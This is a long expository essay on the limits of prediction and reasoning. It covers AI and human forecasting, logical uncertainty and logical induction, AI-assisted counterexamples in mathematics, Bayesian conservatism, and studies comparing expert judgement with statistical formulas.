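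Daniel Reeves, one of the study's four authors, still holds much the same view. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026), he writes that most predictions are about as hard as predicting next month's weather. He expects AI to become only slightly better at them than the best people in the next couple of years, though he allows that a real superintelligence might be different. But he thinks AI will eventually far surpass humans at most things, and he compares judging it by forecasting to judging it by a children's board game that depends entirely on luck.

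### Alexander's three estimates

In his reply, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the writer Scott Alexander says he thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters. He points out that in football, taking account of how good the two teams were reduced the error by 0.8 points, while moving from the formula to the market reduced it by half as much, 0.4 points.

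Alexander also argues that sport is unusually hard to predict, since leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams equal. Goel and colleagues had anticipated this objection and looked separately at football games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record. The market's advantage was still small. Alexander isn't convinced. On the forecasting site Metaculus, where most questions are about geopolitics, professional forecasters beat someone who always says 50% by 0.13 on the Brier score, while the football market beats that person by only 0.04.

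This comparison doesn't show how much better than the professionals a forecaster could do. If a set of questions includes many events that almost certainly won't happen, such as the United States bombing Canada next month, anyone can score better than a person who always says 50%. So the Metaculus figure shows only that those questions are easier to predict than football.

Alexander then asks how much better than humans an AI could become if the improvement were similar to one we have seen before. He uses a scale on which an average person scores 0, professional forecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. To illustrate the results, he imagines a market that gives 50% to an event that will happen, and estimates the average probability that the best possible AI would give it.

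- If the AI improves on the best humans as much as markets improved on simple formulas, it reaches 56 on the scale and says 54%.
- Samotsvety is a team of exceptionally good forecasters. If the AI improves on Samotsvety as much as Samotsvety improved on other professionals, it reaches 65 and says 56%.
- The best chess programs can now give top players a head start of 2.4 pawns and still win. Alexander rounds this up to three pawns, which he takes to be about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. A similar lead in forecasting puts the AI at 85, and it says 62%.

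A move from 50% to 54% is a bigger improvement than it sounds, because these are averages over events that happen, and a good forecaster will sometimes lean the wrong way. Suppose half the events that a market puts at 50% happen, and the AI is calibrated. Its average probability for the ones that happen is then 50% plus twice its resolution. So 54% means a resolution of 0.02, which is what D gained over B by noticing the wind. The AI could achieve this by assigning 64% to half of the events and 36% to the rest. To average 62%, it would have to assign about 75% and 25%. Anyone planning for these events would find either set of forecasts much more useful than a market that gave 50% every time.

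There is little reason to trust the three numbers themselves. Alexander says he guessed some of the points on his scale and relied increasingly on AI for his rough arithmetic. For the second estimate, he assumed that Samotsvety scores 50, based on the team's own account of its record. One of his reviewers suggested that 40 was more realistic. With 40, the same method puts the best possible AI at 45, below the 50 he had assumed for Samotsvety.

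A deeper problem with the estimate from chess is that it can't show how much of the information needed to predict a war is available to anyone beforehand. In chess, both players can see the whole board and no move depends on chance, so a perfect player would know the result of any position under perfect play. The lead that programs have gained over humans there shows how badly people use complete information.

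All three estimates measure how much some earlier improvement was worth, not irreducible error. Alexander presents them as what would follow if AI brought gains like past ones, and accepts that the true figure could be completely different. He also thinks the limit must vary by question. Whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 may depend largely on facts about AI and economics that a brilliant enough person could work out now, whereas a game between equal teams may be close to a coin toss.

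In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), Alexander calls Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction a great test case and expects a decisive answer within two years. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the best AI forecasters are now roughly level with the best humans, which fits both views. If AI forecasts much better than the best human teams from the same information, people were not near the limit. If it stops at about the human level, the result will be harder to interpret, because systems that learned mostly from human writing might share human blind spots. The evidence for a limit would be better if forecasters built in very different ways all stopped at the same score and more time to think didn't help any of them.

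## What thinking adds when no evidence is added

Arithmetic involves no chance, unlike the toss of a biased coin, which nobody can predict perfectly. The number 8051 is all the information needed to determine that it isn't prime, since 8051 = 83 × 97, but most people can't tell until they have done some work.

Ivy divides 8051 by each prime number in turn. The first 22 fail, and on the 23rd try she finds that 83 goes in 97 times. Jon notices that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), so he has both factors after one try.

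Suppose Ivy knows that 11 of the 101 whole numbers from 8,000 to 8,100 are prime, but not which ones. Her credence that 8051 is prime should start at 11%. Once she finds that 8051 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, her credence should rise to 42%, because only 26 numbers in the range pass that test and 11 of them are prime. Only 12 numbers have no divisor among the first 22 primes, and 8051 is one of them, so after 22 divisions she should be 92% sure that it is prime. The next prime, 83, divides 8051 exactly, so her credence should then fall to zero.

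Ivy's credence changed as if she were receiving new evidence, although she was only doing division. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because its limit applies to a reasoner who has already drawn every conclusion from the evidence, and Ivy had not.

### Certainty about everything that follows

Coherence requires certainty about every logical truth, a demand philosophers call logical omniscience. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a coherent person must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

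They distinguish this kind of uncertainty from the ordinary kind using the example of a computer with an input wire and an output wire. You may be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss you didn't see, in which case thinking won't help. Or you may know the input and the program but not have worked out what the program does, and then thinking alone can and should change your credence.

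The statistician I. J. Good saw the difficulty in 1950. He later wrote about probabilities that change as a person reasons, without any new observation, and used chess as an example. Both players can see the whole position, but a player's credence that White is winning may change with every minute of analysis.

Ivy's 42% is irrational by de Finetti's betting test, because she would pay $42 for a ticket that pays $100 if 8051 is prime, and she is certain to lose her money. But a bookmaker who wanted to exploit her would have to know the factors. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a more realistic standard, under which a person has to satisfy the axioms only as far as the logic she knows. Ivy needn't be certain that 8051 is composite until she has found that out.

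Hacking's standard is too lenient, because it would equally allow Ivy to be 99% sure after three divisions that the number is prime. If she faced all 26 numbers that those divisions don't rule out and said 42% each time, her Brier score would average 0.24. If she said 99% each time, it would average 0.57, and lower scores are better. So some credences are better than others even about questions that logic has already settled, and a theory of reasoning should explain why.

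### Mercury and the problem of old evidence

The same gap in the theory causes trouble in science. According to the usual Bayesian definition, as Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, states it, evidence E confirms a theory T for someone if their probability for T given E is higher than their probability for T. The first of these is

P(T given E) = P(T and E) / P(E)

If you already know E, then P(E) is 1 and P(T and E) equals P(T). The two sides of the comparison are therefore equal, so a known fact can never confirm anything.

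In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that this would rule out Mercury's orbit as support for general relativity. In 1859, long before Einstein's calculation in 1915, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier had reported that the orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. He suggested that an unseen planet was responsible, but nobody found one.

The philosopher Daniel Garber answered that Einstein learned in 1915 that his theory implied Mercury's motion. Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* treats "theory T implies evidence E" as a statement a person can be uncertain about, so discovering that it is true can raise their credence in T. Jeffrey's *Bayesianism with a Human Face* therefore renames the problem of old evidence "new explanation of common knowledge".

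Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Einstein gave his theory a 5% chance before doing the calculation, or odds of 1 to 19. If the theory was true, the calculation was almost certain to give the observed figure. If it was false, a match would have been luck, with a chance of perhaps 1 in 50. The likelihood ratio of a match is then 50, so the odds become 50 to 19 and the probability rises to 72%. The calculation could easily have given a different figure. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso had tried it with an earlier version of the theory and got less than half the observed figure.

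Garber's answer works better for Einstein than for a student who hears about general relativity and Mercury's motion in the same lecture. The student was never uncertain whether the theory implied the motion, but the motion is still a good reason for her to believe the theory. Comparing likelihoods may be enough in her case, because the motion is far more probable under general relativity than under Newton's theory without a hidden planet, no matter when anyone learned of the motion or the theories.

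Neither answer covers the hardest part of what Einstein did, which was to think of the theory.

### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and his co-authors, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offer the most developed theory of what credences someone should have while still working things out. They imagine a reasoner who posts a price every day for a ticket on each mathematical statement. A ticket is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 42 cents means a credence of 42%. Meanwhile, a slow process, such as mathematicians checking every step, publishes a few more theorems each day.

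Traders are computer programs that buy and sell at the posted prices. The time a trader needs to choose its trades can grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of days. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains are unlimited but its possible losses are not. Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a proof appears on day 100. A trader that buys one ticket a day has risked $50 by then, and it makes a certain 50 cents on every ticket it buys afterwards, so its gains grow without limit.

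The reasoner satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no trader with limited computing power can exploit its prices. This is weaker than de Finetti's rule that nobody should be able to make a sure profit from your credences, because a trader with unlimited computing power could still take the reasoner's money.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet the criterion. Each day the program combines more traders into one large trader, then looks for prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because each trader is required to change its orders smoothly as prices change. Otherwise a statement like "my price today is below 50 cents" would have no stable price, because everyone would buy it below 50 cents, where it is true, and sell it at 50 cents or more, where it is false.

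The criterion implies that every credence eventually settles. If a price swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The credences are also coherent in the limit. A trader can correct the market without understanding the statements. For example, if the tickets for a statement and its negation cost 40 and 50 cents, buying both gives a sure profit of 10 cents.

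Most interestingly, the reasoner learns to assign sensible probabilities to claims it hasn't yet proved. If a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general and the program takes longer and longer to run, the reasoner will eventually be nearly certain by day *n* that the *n*th output is one of those numbers, even if the run itself would finish long afterwards. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the next ones. If the digits of π are hard to predict, the reasoner also learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a distant digit is a 7.

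These guarantees take hold "eventually", and no computer program can calculate in general how long that will be, because such a program could also decide whether any given statement has a proof, which is known to be impossible. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the running time as "abysmal". There is also no obvious way to make the program concentrate on one question, so it might work for a century on arithmetic unrelated to 8051. The program finds new theories for old evidence only by trying every possible pattern.

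The theory helps describe good credences about unsolved problems, and it gives a reason to prefer Ivy's 42% to 99%. Anyone who said 99% for every number that survives three divisions would steadily lose bets to a trader who noticed how often such numbers are composite. But the theory doesn't explain how Jon came to think of 90².

### What updating costs

A person who has every hypothesis and probability she needs may still be unable to calculate the posterior. Suppose a doctor's model contains 30 diseases, and a patient might have any combination of them. There are 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. With 100 diseases there are about 10³⁰, and Bayes' rule in principle requires summing over all of them.

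There are shortcuts when most diseases have little to do with each other, but a 1990 proof by the computer scientist Gregory Cooper suggests that no shortcut works in every case. Cooper showed that calculating exact probabilities is NP-hard in belief networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of each event depends on a few others. A fast method for all belief networks would therefore also give a fast method for a large class of problems for which nobody has found one.

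Cooper's proof turns a logical puzzle into a network. The puzzle asks whether some way of setting a list of switches satisfies a list of conditions. In the network, a fair coin decides each switch, and a further event happens if and only if all the conditions hold. The probability of that event is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so anyone who could always calculate the probability quickly could always solve the puzzle quickly. The result concerns the worst cases, and many networks that people actually use are much easier. But if most computer scientists are right that no method can solve every such puzzle quickly, then no physical reasoner, human or not, can always do exact updating quickly.

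If thinking has a cost, it would be useful to measure how much a reasoner with a given budget can get out of the evidence. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, do this by changing one thing in Shannon's definition. They fix a set of methods that the reasoner is able to carry out, and define

usable information = best score without the evidence − best score with it

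where each score is the expected logarithmic score of the best method in the set. If the set includes every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information.

Someone picks a number from 8,000 to 8,100 at random, shows it to Ivy and asks whether it is prime. Before she sees the number, her uncertainty about the answer is about 0.50 bits. Seeing the number removes all of that uncertainty for anyone who can calculate without limit. The same number gives Ivy about 0.24 bits of usable information if she has time only to divide by 2, 3 and 5, and 0.45 bits if she has time for 22 divisions.

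Xu and colleagues use the example of messages encrypted with RSA. The sender uses a public number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can factor it can read the message. A number as small as 8051 is easy to factor, but the numbers used in practice have hundreds of digits. Suppose an intercepted letter reveals whether an army will attack, and beforehand an attack is as likely as not. The encrypted letter contains one bit of information about the attack, but someone who can't factor the number can use practically none of it. Once the letter is decrypted, anyone who can read it can use the whole bit.

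Computation can therefore increase usable information. This doesn't conflict with the data-processing inequality because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, processing only makes existing information easier to use.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that the older theory has trouble explaining some familiar achievements. AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human using only the rules and games against itself. The rules fit on a page, and the games added almost no information in Shannon's sense, yet AlphaZero learned a great deal. Mathematicians likewise learn by deriving theorems from axioms. Finzi and colleagues propose measuring how much structure a reasoner with limited computing power can learn from data, separately from what looks random to it. The result depends on the reasoner. For example, a good random-number program computes its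 output from a short starting number, but the output looks random to anyone who can't work out that number.

### Whether the ideal Bayesian is thinking

The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that we can learn much about reasoning from the ideal Bayesian. In *Against strong bayesianism*, he considers Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that takes its responses from a gigantic table. If the table listed the best possible action for every situation that could arise in the next million years, Blockhead would behave like a superintelligence without doing anything like thinking, and nobody would study it to learn how to think. Ngo argues that a reasoner with Solomonoff's prior is similar, because it simulates every logically possible universe and discards those that don't match its observations.

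He adds that people would often reason worse if they copied the ideal. An ideal Bayesian never needs to return to old evidence, because she took full account of it at the time. She considers every far-fetched hypothesis, and she gains nothing by making a prediction before she looks at the data. A human scientist needs to return to old evidence, ignore most far-fetched hypotheses, and commit to predictions in advance so that she can't fool herself afterwards.

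A commenter compares the ideal Bayesian to the Carnot engine, an abstract engine with the greatest efficiency that physics allows. An engineer can use the theory to calculate that an engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most half of its heat into work, and then see how far a real engine falls short of that limit. Knowing the theory doesn't by itself save any fuel.

Ngo is correct that the ideal doesn't tell anyone how to reason, but it still seems the right standard for judging the result. The perfect answer to Ivy's question is "83 and 97". That answer doesn't help her decide whether to start with small primes or look for squares, but anyone marking her work needs it. Ngo himself accepts that a proper scoring rule is the way to judge credences.

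The ideal leaves out the fact that good methods depend on the problem. Jon's trick worked at once because 83 and 97 are close together. For 8049, which is 3 × 2683, Ivy's method succeeds on the second division, while Jon would have to try 1,254 squares. A reasoner who could tell in advance which method to use would save a lot of work with no more information than either of them had.

### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

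Mathematics has the clearest examples of conclusions that people have missed, because everyone starts from the same axioms. In July 2026, an AI system helped find one that mathematicians had missed since 1939.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns rules that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Some of these rules are reversible, meaning you can always work out the original numbers from the result. A rule's Jacobian determinant is a formula for how much the rule stretches or squeezes small regions around each point. If the determinant is never zero, you can reverse the rule as long as you know roughly where you started. The conjecture was that you can then always reverse it, even without knowing this.

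This is easy to prove for single numbers. For lists of three it is false, and the mathematician Terence Tao gives the counterexample in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). It turns *x*, *y* and *z* into

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. But the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the result doesn't determine which of the three it came from. Checking this takes a few minutes. For example, the last line for the second point gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0.

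Finding it was harder. With formulas of this size, about 1,300 coefficients in the determinant have to cancel, while each of the three formulas has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed.

Mathematicians have since found a reason it works. An expression with three factors, such as (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3), can be split into one factor and a product of two in three different ways, so someone who sees only the whole expression can't tell which factor was on its own. But if they know roughly which one it was, they can identify it exactly. The conjecture ruled out this combination. The remaining step reduces the problem to three dimensions, and Tao says he has no completely satisfying geometric explanation of why that is possible. When he wrote, the conjecture was still open for lists of two numbers.

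Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced the result on 20 July. He credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to the formulas, according to *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026). Ramos and colleagues independently checked the formulas with a proof-checking program.

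### The unit distance problem

Two months earlier, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when *n* points are placed on a flat surface. With unit spacing, a straight row gives *n* − 1 such pairs, and a large square grid gives about 2*n*.

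Erdős did better by choosing another distance in the grid. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², a point well inside the grid has 16 neighbours at a distance of √65, compared with 4 at a distance of 1. Shrinking the grid so that √65 becomes the unit gives about 8*n* pairs. Numbers with more suitable prime factors give more neighbours, so the number of pairs can grow faster than any fixed multiple of *n*, though only slightly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that the maximum number of pairs grows more slowly than *n* raised to any fixed power above 1.

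OpenAI's model proved that it can. Erdős's grid corresponds to numbers of the form a + bi, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Erdős used more and more primes within this number system, whereas the model's proof keeps a fixed set of primes and uses larger and larger number systems. As the systems grow, those primes split into more factors, which produces more unit distances. The points form a regular lattice in many dimensions, and projecting part of it onto a plane gives the arrangement.

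*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof and discusses how people had missed it. In the paper's worked example, the power of *n* exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin, a co-author, has since raised the power to about 1.014, according to *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026). The best proven upper limit is still 4/3. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a computer-checked version of the disproof that is 14,831 lines long and takes two older theorems as given.

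The result matters here partly because most of the ideas in the proof, including those theorems, were already in print. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, thinks a human would have needed an unlikely combination of habits and knowledge to find the proof. They would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove something Erdős believed, expect other number systems to help, and know the advanced theory of those systems.

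Each of these was a real obstacle. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had thought a little about the problem, but it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. Jacob Tsimerman did look for a counterexample, and even thought of using larger and larger number systems, but found the idea too intimidating to pursue. Sawin explains that if you take the natural first step and replace Erdős's number system with any other single one, the number of pairs grows at essentially the same rate, so there is no sign that the choice of system matters.

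Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the same expertise as the people who studied the AI's proof would have found a counterexample if it had spent as much time looking for one. But nobody had any particular reason to bring such a group together. If she is right, people could have reached the conclusion but didn't because their attention was elsewhere.

Gowers suggests measuring how far away the proof was by the length of the shortest series of hints that would let an expert complete it. "Look for a counterexample" is a single bit, since the alternative is "look for a proof". An expert without a hint of *k* bits can try all 2ᵏ possibilities, so 20 missing bits could take her up to about a million attempts. Gowers guesses that this proof needed fairly few hints, and far fewer than Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related problem. Such hints narrow the expert's search without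 giving her any new evidence about the world.

The episode also shows how people can misread a lack of counterexamples. Suppose you start out 50% sure of a conjecture, and nobody has found a counterexample in 80 years. If people searched so thoroughly that they had a 95% chance of finding a counterexample if the conjecture were false, you should now be about 95% sure that it is true. If hardly anyone looked and that chance was only 20%, you should be about 56% sure. According to Bloom, most of the human effort on this problem had probably gone into trying to prove the conjecture. The lack of a counterexample was therefore weaker evidence for the conjecture than mathematicians supposed.

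### Proof and prediction

These results show that people haven't drawn all the important conclusions from what they already know. In two well-known problems, the premises were available to everyone and many able people had tried, yet the accepted answer was wrong. The results don't show that AI reasons better than mathematicians in general. Wood points out that the published success leaves out the times an AI has claimed a proof and been mistaken. The model also had an enormous range of mathematics to draw on, so the comparison doesn't hold background knowledge fixed.

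Success in mathematics doesn't imply the same kind of success in forecasting. Failed attempts hardly matter in mathematics, because a proof is much easier to check than to find. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of finding a correct proof each time it tries. In 500 independent attempts, it has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one, and a proof checker can pick it out from the failures. If the system makes 500 forecasts of an election, there is no way to tell which is best until the votes are counted. Averaging the forecasts may remove some noise, but it won't recover the one that happened to be right.

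Thinking can resolve some uncertainties without new evidence, but not others. With enough thought, anyone's credence that 8051 is prime would fall to zero. Someone who knows only that a coin lands heads 80% of the time should still give the next flip an 80% chance of heads after a thousand years of thought.

Many questions about uncertain events are partly calculation problems, like factoring a number. A forecaster may have good credences about how each American state will vote and how the states' results are correlated. She still has to work out how likely each candidate is to reach 270 electoral votes. A better calculation could improve that estimate, but she couldn't learn from it what undecided voters will do.

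## How far people fall short of their evidence

In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards used bags of poker chips to measure how far people's conclusions fall short of their evidence. With a bag of chips, anyone can calculate what the evidence supports, which nobody can do for an election forecaster's evidence.

### Bags of chips

One bag holds 70% red chips and 30% blue ones, and another holds 30% red and 70% blue. An experimenter tosses a coin to choose a bag. She draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next, and gets eight red and four blue. How likely is it that she has the mostly red bag?

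People typically say 70% to 80%. The right answer is about 97%. A red chip is 7/3 times as probable from the mostly red bag as from the other, and a blue chip 3/7 times. The four blue chips therefore cancel four of the red ones, and the likelihood ratio of the whole sample is

(7/3)⁸ × (3/7)⁴ = (7/3)⁴ ≈ 29.6

The bags were equally likely at the start, so the odds are now 29.6 to 1. Someone who says 70% after 12 draws with four more red chips than blue has updated only as much as a single red chip would justify.

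Edwards called this conservatism. In *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968), he estimated that people need two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one observation should. On samples like this one, a person who says 75% has an expected Brier score of 0.079, about two and a half times the best possible score of 0.032.

Edwards thought people understood what each chip meant and erred mainly in combining the chips. He proposed that people judge the strength of each piece of evidence and a computer do the multiplying. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that people came closer to Bayes' rule when each observation was weaker evidence. This fits the later finding by Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler that people react too little to strong evidence and too much to weak evidence.

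A more charitable explanation is that observations outside the laboratory are seldom independent. If twelve newspapers report a coup, they may all have the story from the same agency, so a sensible reader gives them less weight than twelve independent reports. Someone who applies this habit to the bags will be too cautious, because those draws are independent. The psychologist Craig McKenzie, in a history of this research, describes many strategies that look irrational in experiments but work well in the conditions people normally face.

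By 1972 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had reached a harsher verdict, that man "is not Bayesian at all". They gave participants short personality sketches of people supposedly drawn at random from a pool of 100 engineers and lawyers. Some participants read that 30 of the 100 were engineers, and others read that 70 were. If a sketch should have left the first group 50% confident that the person was an engineer, it should have left the second group 84% confident. But the two groups gave nearly the same answers, apparently judging only how much the sketch sounded like an engineer.

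Critics replied that the experimenters' own answers were sometimes open to question. In one puzzle, 85% of a city's cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness to an accident at night says the cab was blue, and in a test the witness identified each colour correctly 80% of the time. Bayes' rule seems to put the probability that the cab was blue at 0.12/(0.12 + 0.17), or 41%, but the median answer was 80%. Michael Birnbaum pointed out that this calculation assumes the witness behaved the same way in the street as in the test, where the colours were equally common. A witness who knows that most cabs are green may say "blue" only when the cab looks very blue. Such a report is stronger evidence, so the right answer would then be well above 41%.

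### Life spans, films and pharaohs

Students did much better on questions about familiar things. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked 350 undergraduates questions such as how long an 18-year-old man will live, or how much a film that has taken $10 million so far will earn in total. They compared the answers with those of an ideal Bayesian who knew the real statistics.

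Suppose you meet a man aged *t*. If his life will last *T* years in all, and you were equally likely to meet him at any point in it, the probability of meeting him in any particular year is 1/T. So the posterior for each possible life span is

P(T given t) ∝ P(T) × 1/T, for T of at least t

The ideal prediction is the median of this distribution, since the true life span is equally likely to fall above or below it. The rule for calculating it depends on the prior. Life spans cluster around 75 years, so the best guess for a man of 18, 39 or 51 is about 75, and for a man of 75 it is a few years more. Most films earn little and a few earn enormous sums, so the best guess for a film's total takings is about 1.5 times its takings so far. Applied to life spans, the film rule would give absurd predictions, such as a 10-year-old girl dying at 15 and her 75-year-old grandfather living to 112.

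The students' median answers were indistinguishable from the ideal for life spans, poem lengths, film running times, film earnings and the careers of members of the US House of Representatives. They were also close for cake-baking times, which follow an irregular pattern that no simple formula describes. For the reigns of pharaohs, the answers had the right form but were too high. The ideal is to add about 6.5 years to however long the pharaoh has already ruled. Another 35 students, when asked for a typical reign, gave a median of 30 years, roughly double the real figure. Someone who believed that figure should add about 12 years, which is close to what the first group added, so the first group had handled the evidence well but started from a poor prior.

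But each of these medians summarises some 25 to 40 people. Suppose three students predict that an 18-year-old will live to 55, 75 and 95. Their median is ideal, yet two of them are 20 years out. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition: The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?*, argued that something like this explains the result. They showed that the group could be this accurate even if each person made a simple guess from only two remembered examples, such as two old men or two films. The spread of the answers also fitted this account better than the idea that every student knew the real statistics.

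So the experiment is good evidence that people's judgements aren't systematically far off on familiar questions. It is much weaker evidence that a typical individual gets close to the best possible answer, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in a median.

### Experts against formulas

Professionals who make the same kind of judgement every week often predict no better than a simple statistical formula. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the two on questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole or a student would pass a course. In all but perhaps one of them, the formula did at least as well as the professionals.

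In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues repeated the comparison with 136 studies of health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and the experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two performed about equally well. Experience made no clear difference, and the experts did worse relative to the formulas when they had interviewed the person.

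Most of these comparisons don't hold background knowledge fixed. Someone who fits a formula to hundreds of past cases with known outcomes has evidence that a clinician may never have seen in one place. Lewis Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) avoids this problem. It used the judgements of 29 clinicians who had rated whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was more likely neurotic or psychotic, using only 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. For each clinician, Goldberg found the weights on the 11 scores that best reproduced that clinician's ratings. He fitted these formulas without using the patients' real diagnoses.

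The formulas were more accurate than the clinicians they copied. The clinicians' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the true diagnosis, compared with 0.31 for the formulas, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

To see how this can happen, split each rating into the part that follows the clinician's usual weights and a remainder that depends on mood, tiredness or the patient seen just before. If the remainder has no connection with the diagnosis, it adds variation to the ratings without adding accuracy. The correlation then shrinks:

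correlation of ratings = correlation of formula × √(share of the variance that follows the weights)

If four fifths of the variance follows the weights and the other fifth is unrelated to the outcome, 0.31 falls to 0.31 × √0.8, or 0.28, which explains the whole difference. In practice, the remaining fifth probably contained a little real insight and rather more inconsistency. The formula gives two patients with the same scores the same rating, but the clinician may not.

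A formula whose weights came from the real diagnoses reached 0.46. Most of the gap between 0.28 and 0.46 therefore came from the clinicians weighting the scores badly rather than from their inconsistency. They could hardly have found the best weights without a record of how earlier patients turned out.

An expert can notice facts that a formula leaves out, which is the usual defence of expert judgement. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts with 90% confidence that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we have just learned that he broke his leg, so we would be right to overrule it. Grove and colleagues' results suggest that experts too often think they have found such an exception. If experts overruled formulas only for good reasons, they would regularly predict better than the formulas do.

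### Judges and bail

Deciding whether to release a defendant before trial is a harder test of this defence, because the judge sees the defendant, while a formula uses only the file. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied roughly 750,000 such decisions in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges there were legally required to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. The researchers trained a program to predict this risk from the charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age.

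If the program chose whom to jail, and jailed as many people as the judges did, missed court dates would fall by an estimated 24.7% at most. Alternatively, the city could use the program to jail up to an estimated 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed dates.

Such estimates are uncertain because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. The judge jails 30 who seem hostile and releases 70, of whom 10% miss court. If 40% of those jailed would have missed court, the true rate for the whole group is 19%. A program that learns only from those released will estimate 10%, and the judge will seem to have jailed 30 people for no reason.

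Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with part of this by relying on two facts: some judges are much more lenient than others, and cases are assigned to them more or less at random. They started with the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released. The program then picked the riskiest of these to jail until it had jailed as many people as stricter judges do. Everyone it left free had in fact been released, so their behaviour is on record and doesn't have to be guessed. The second most lenient fifth of judges had about 10% fewer missed court dates than the most lenient fifth. By jailing the same number of extra people, the program would have reduced missed dates by about 20%.

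This method can test only policies that jail more people than the lenient judges did. The estimate that the city could safely release many of those it jails still relies on assuming that they would behave like released defendants with similar files.

Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the program rated riskiest, and more than half of those released missed court. If the judges saw something reassuring in these defendants, it was a poor guide. The researchers also repeated Goldberg's method by training a program to imitate the judges' decisions, and it too did better than the judges. This suggests that much of what judges respond to in the courtroom, beyond the file, is unrelated to whether the defendant will come back.

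Judges might have had other aims, such as preventing violence, but Kleinberg and colleagues found that their program could also reduce arrests for violent crime. The more serious limitation is that the program had learned from over 200,000 earlier cases, whereas a judge seldom finds out systematically what happened to the people she released. The study shows that the files supported better decisions, but not how much better a judge could have done without that record of outcomes.

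### Bias, information and noise

Goldberg's clinicians and the judges both seem to have lost accuracy through inconsistency, but they made other errors too. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) developed the BIN model to measure how much each kind of error contributes. They explain it with the example of estimating how likely two tosses of a fair coin are to both land heads.

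As in the earlier example with two tosses, seeing the first should move a forecaster's probability of two heads from 25% to either 0% or 50%. This variation is useful because it is correlated with the outcome. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36% without seeing a toss, which is too high on average. Someone who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first will also vary between 0% and 50%, but their forecasts will be uncorrelated with the outcome.

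In this example the three quantities are

bias = average forecast − how often the event happens

information = covariance of forecast and outcome

noise = variance of forecast − covariance of forecast and outcome

The covariance measures how far the forecast and the outcome rise and fall together. Expanding the square in the Brier score gives

Brier score = uncertainty − information + noise + bias²

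where the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875, as in Murphy's analysis.

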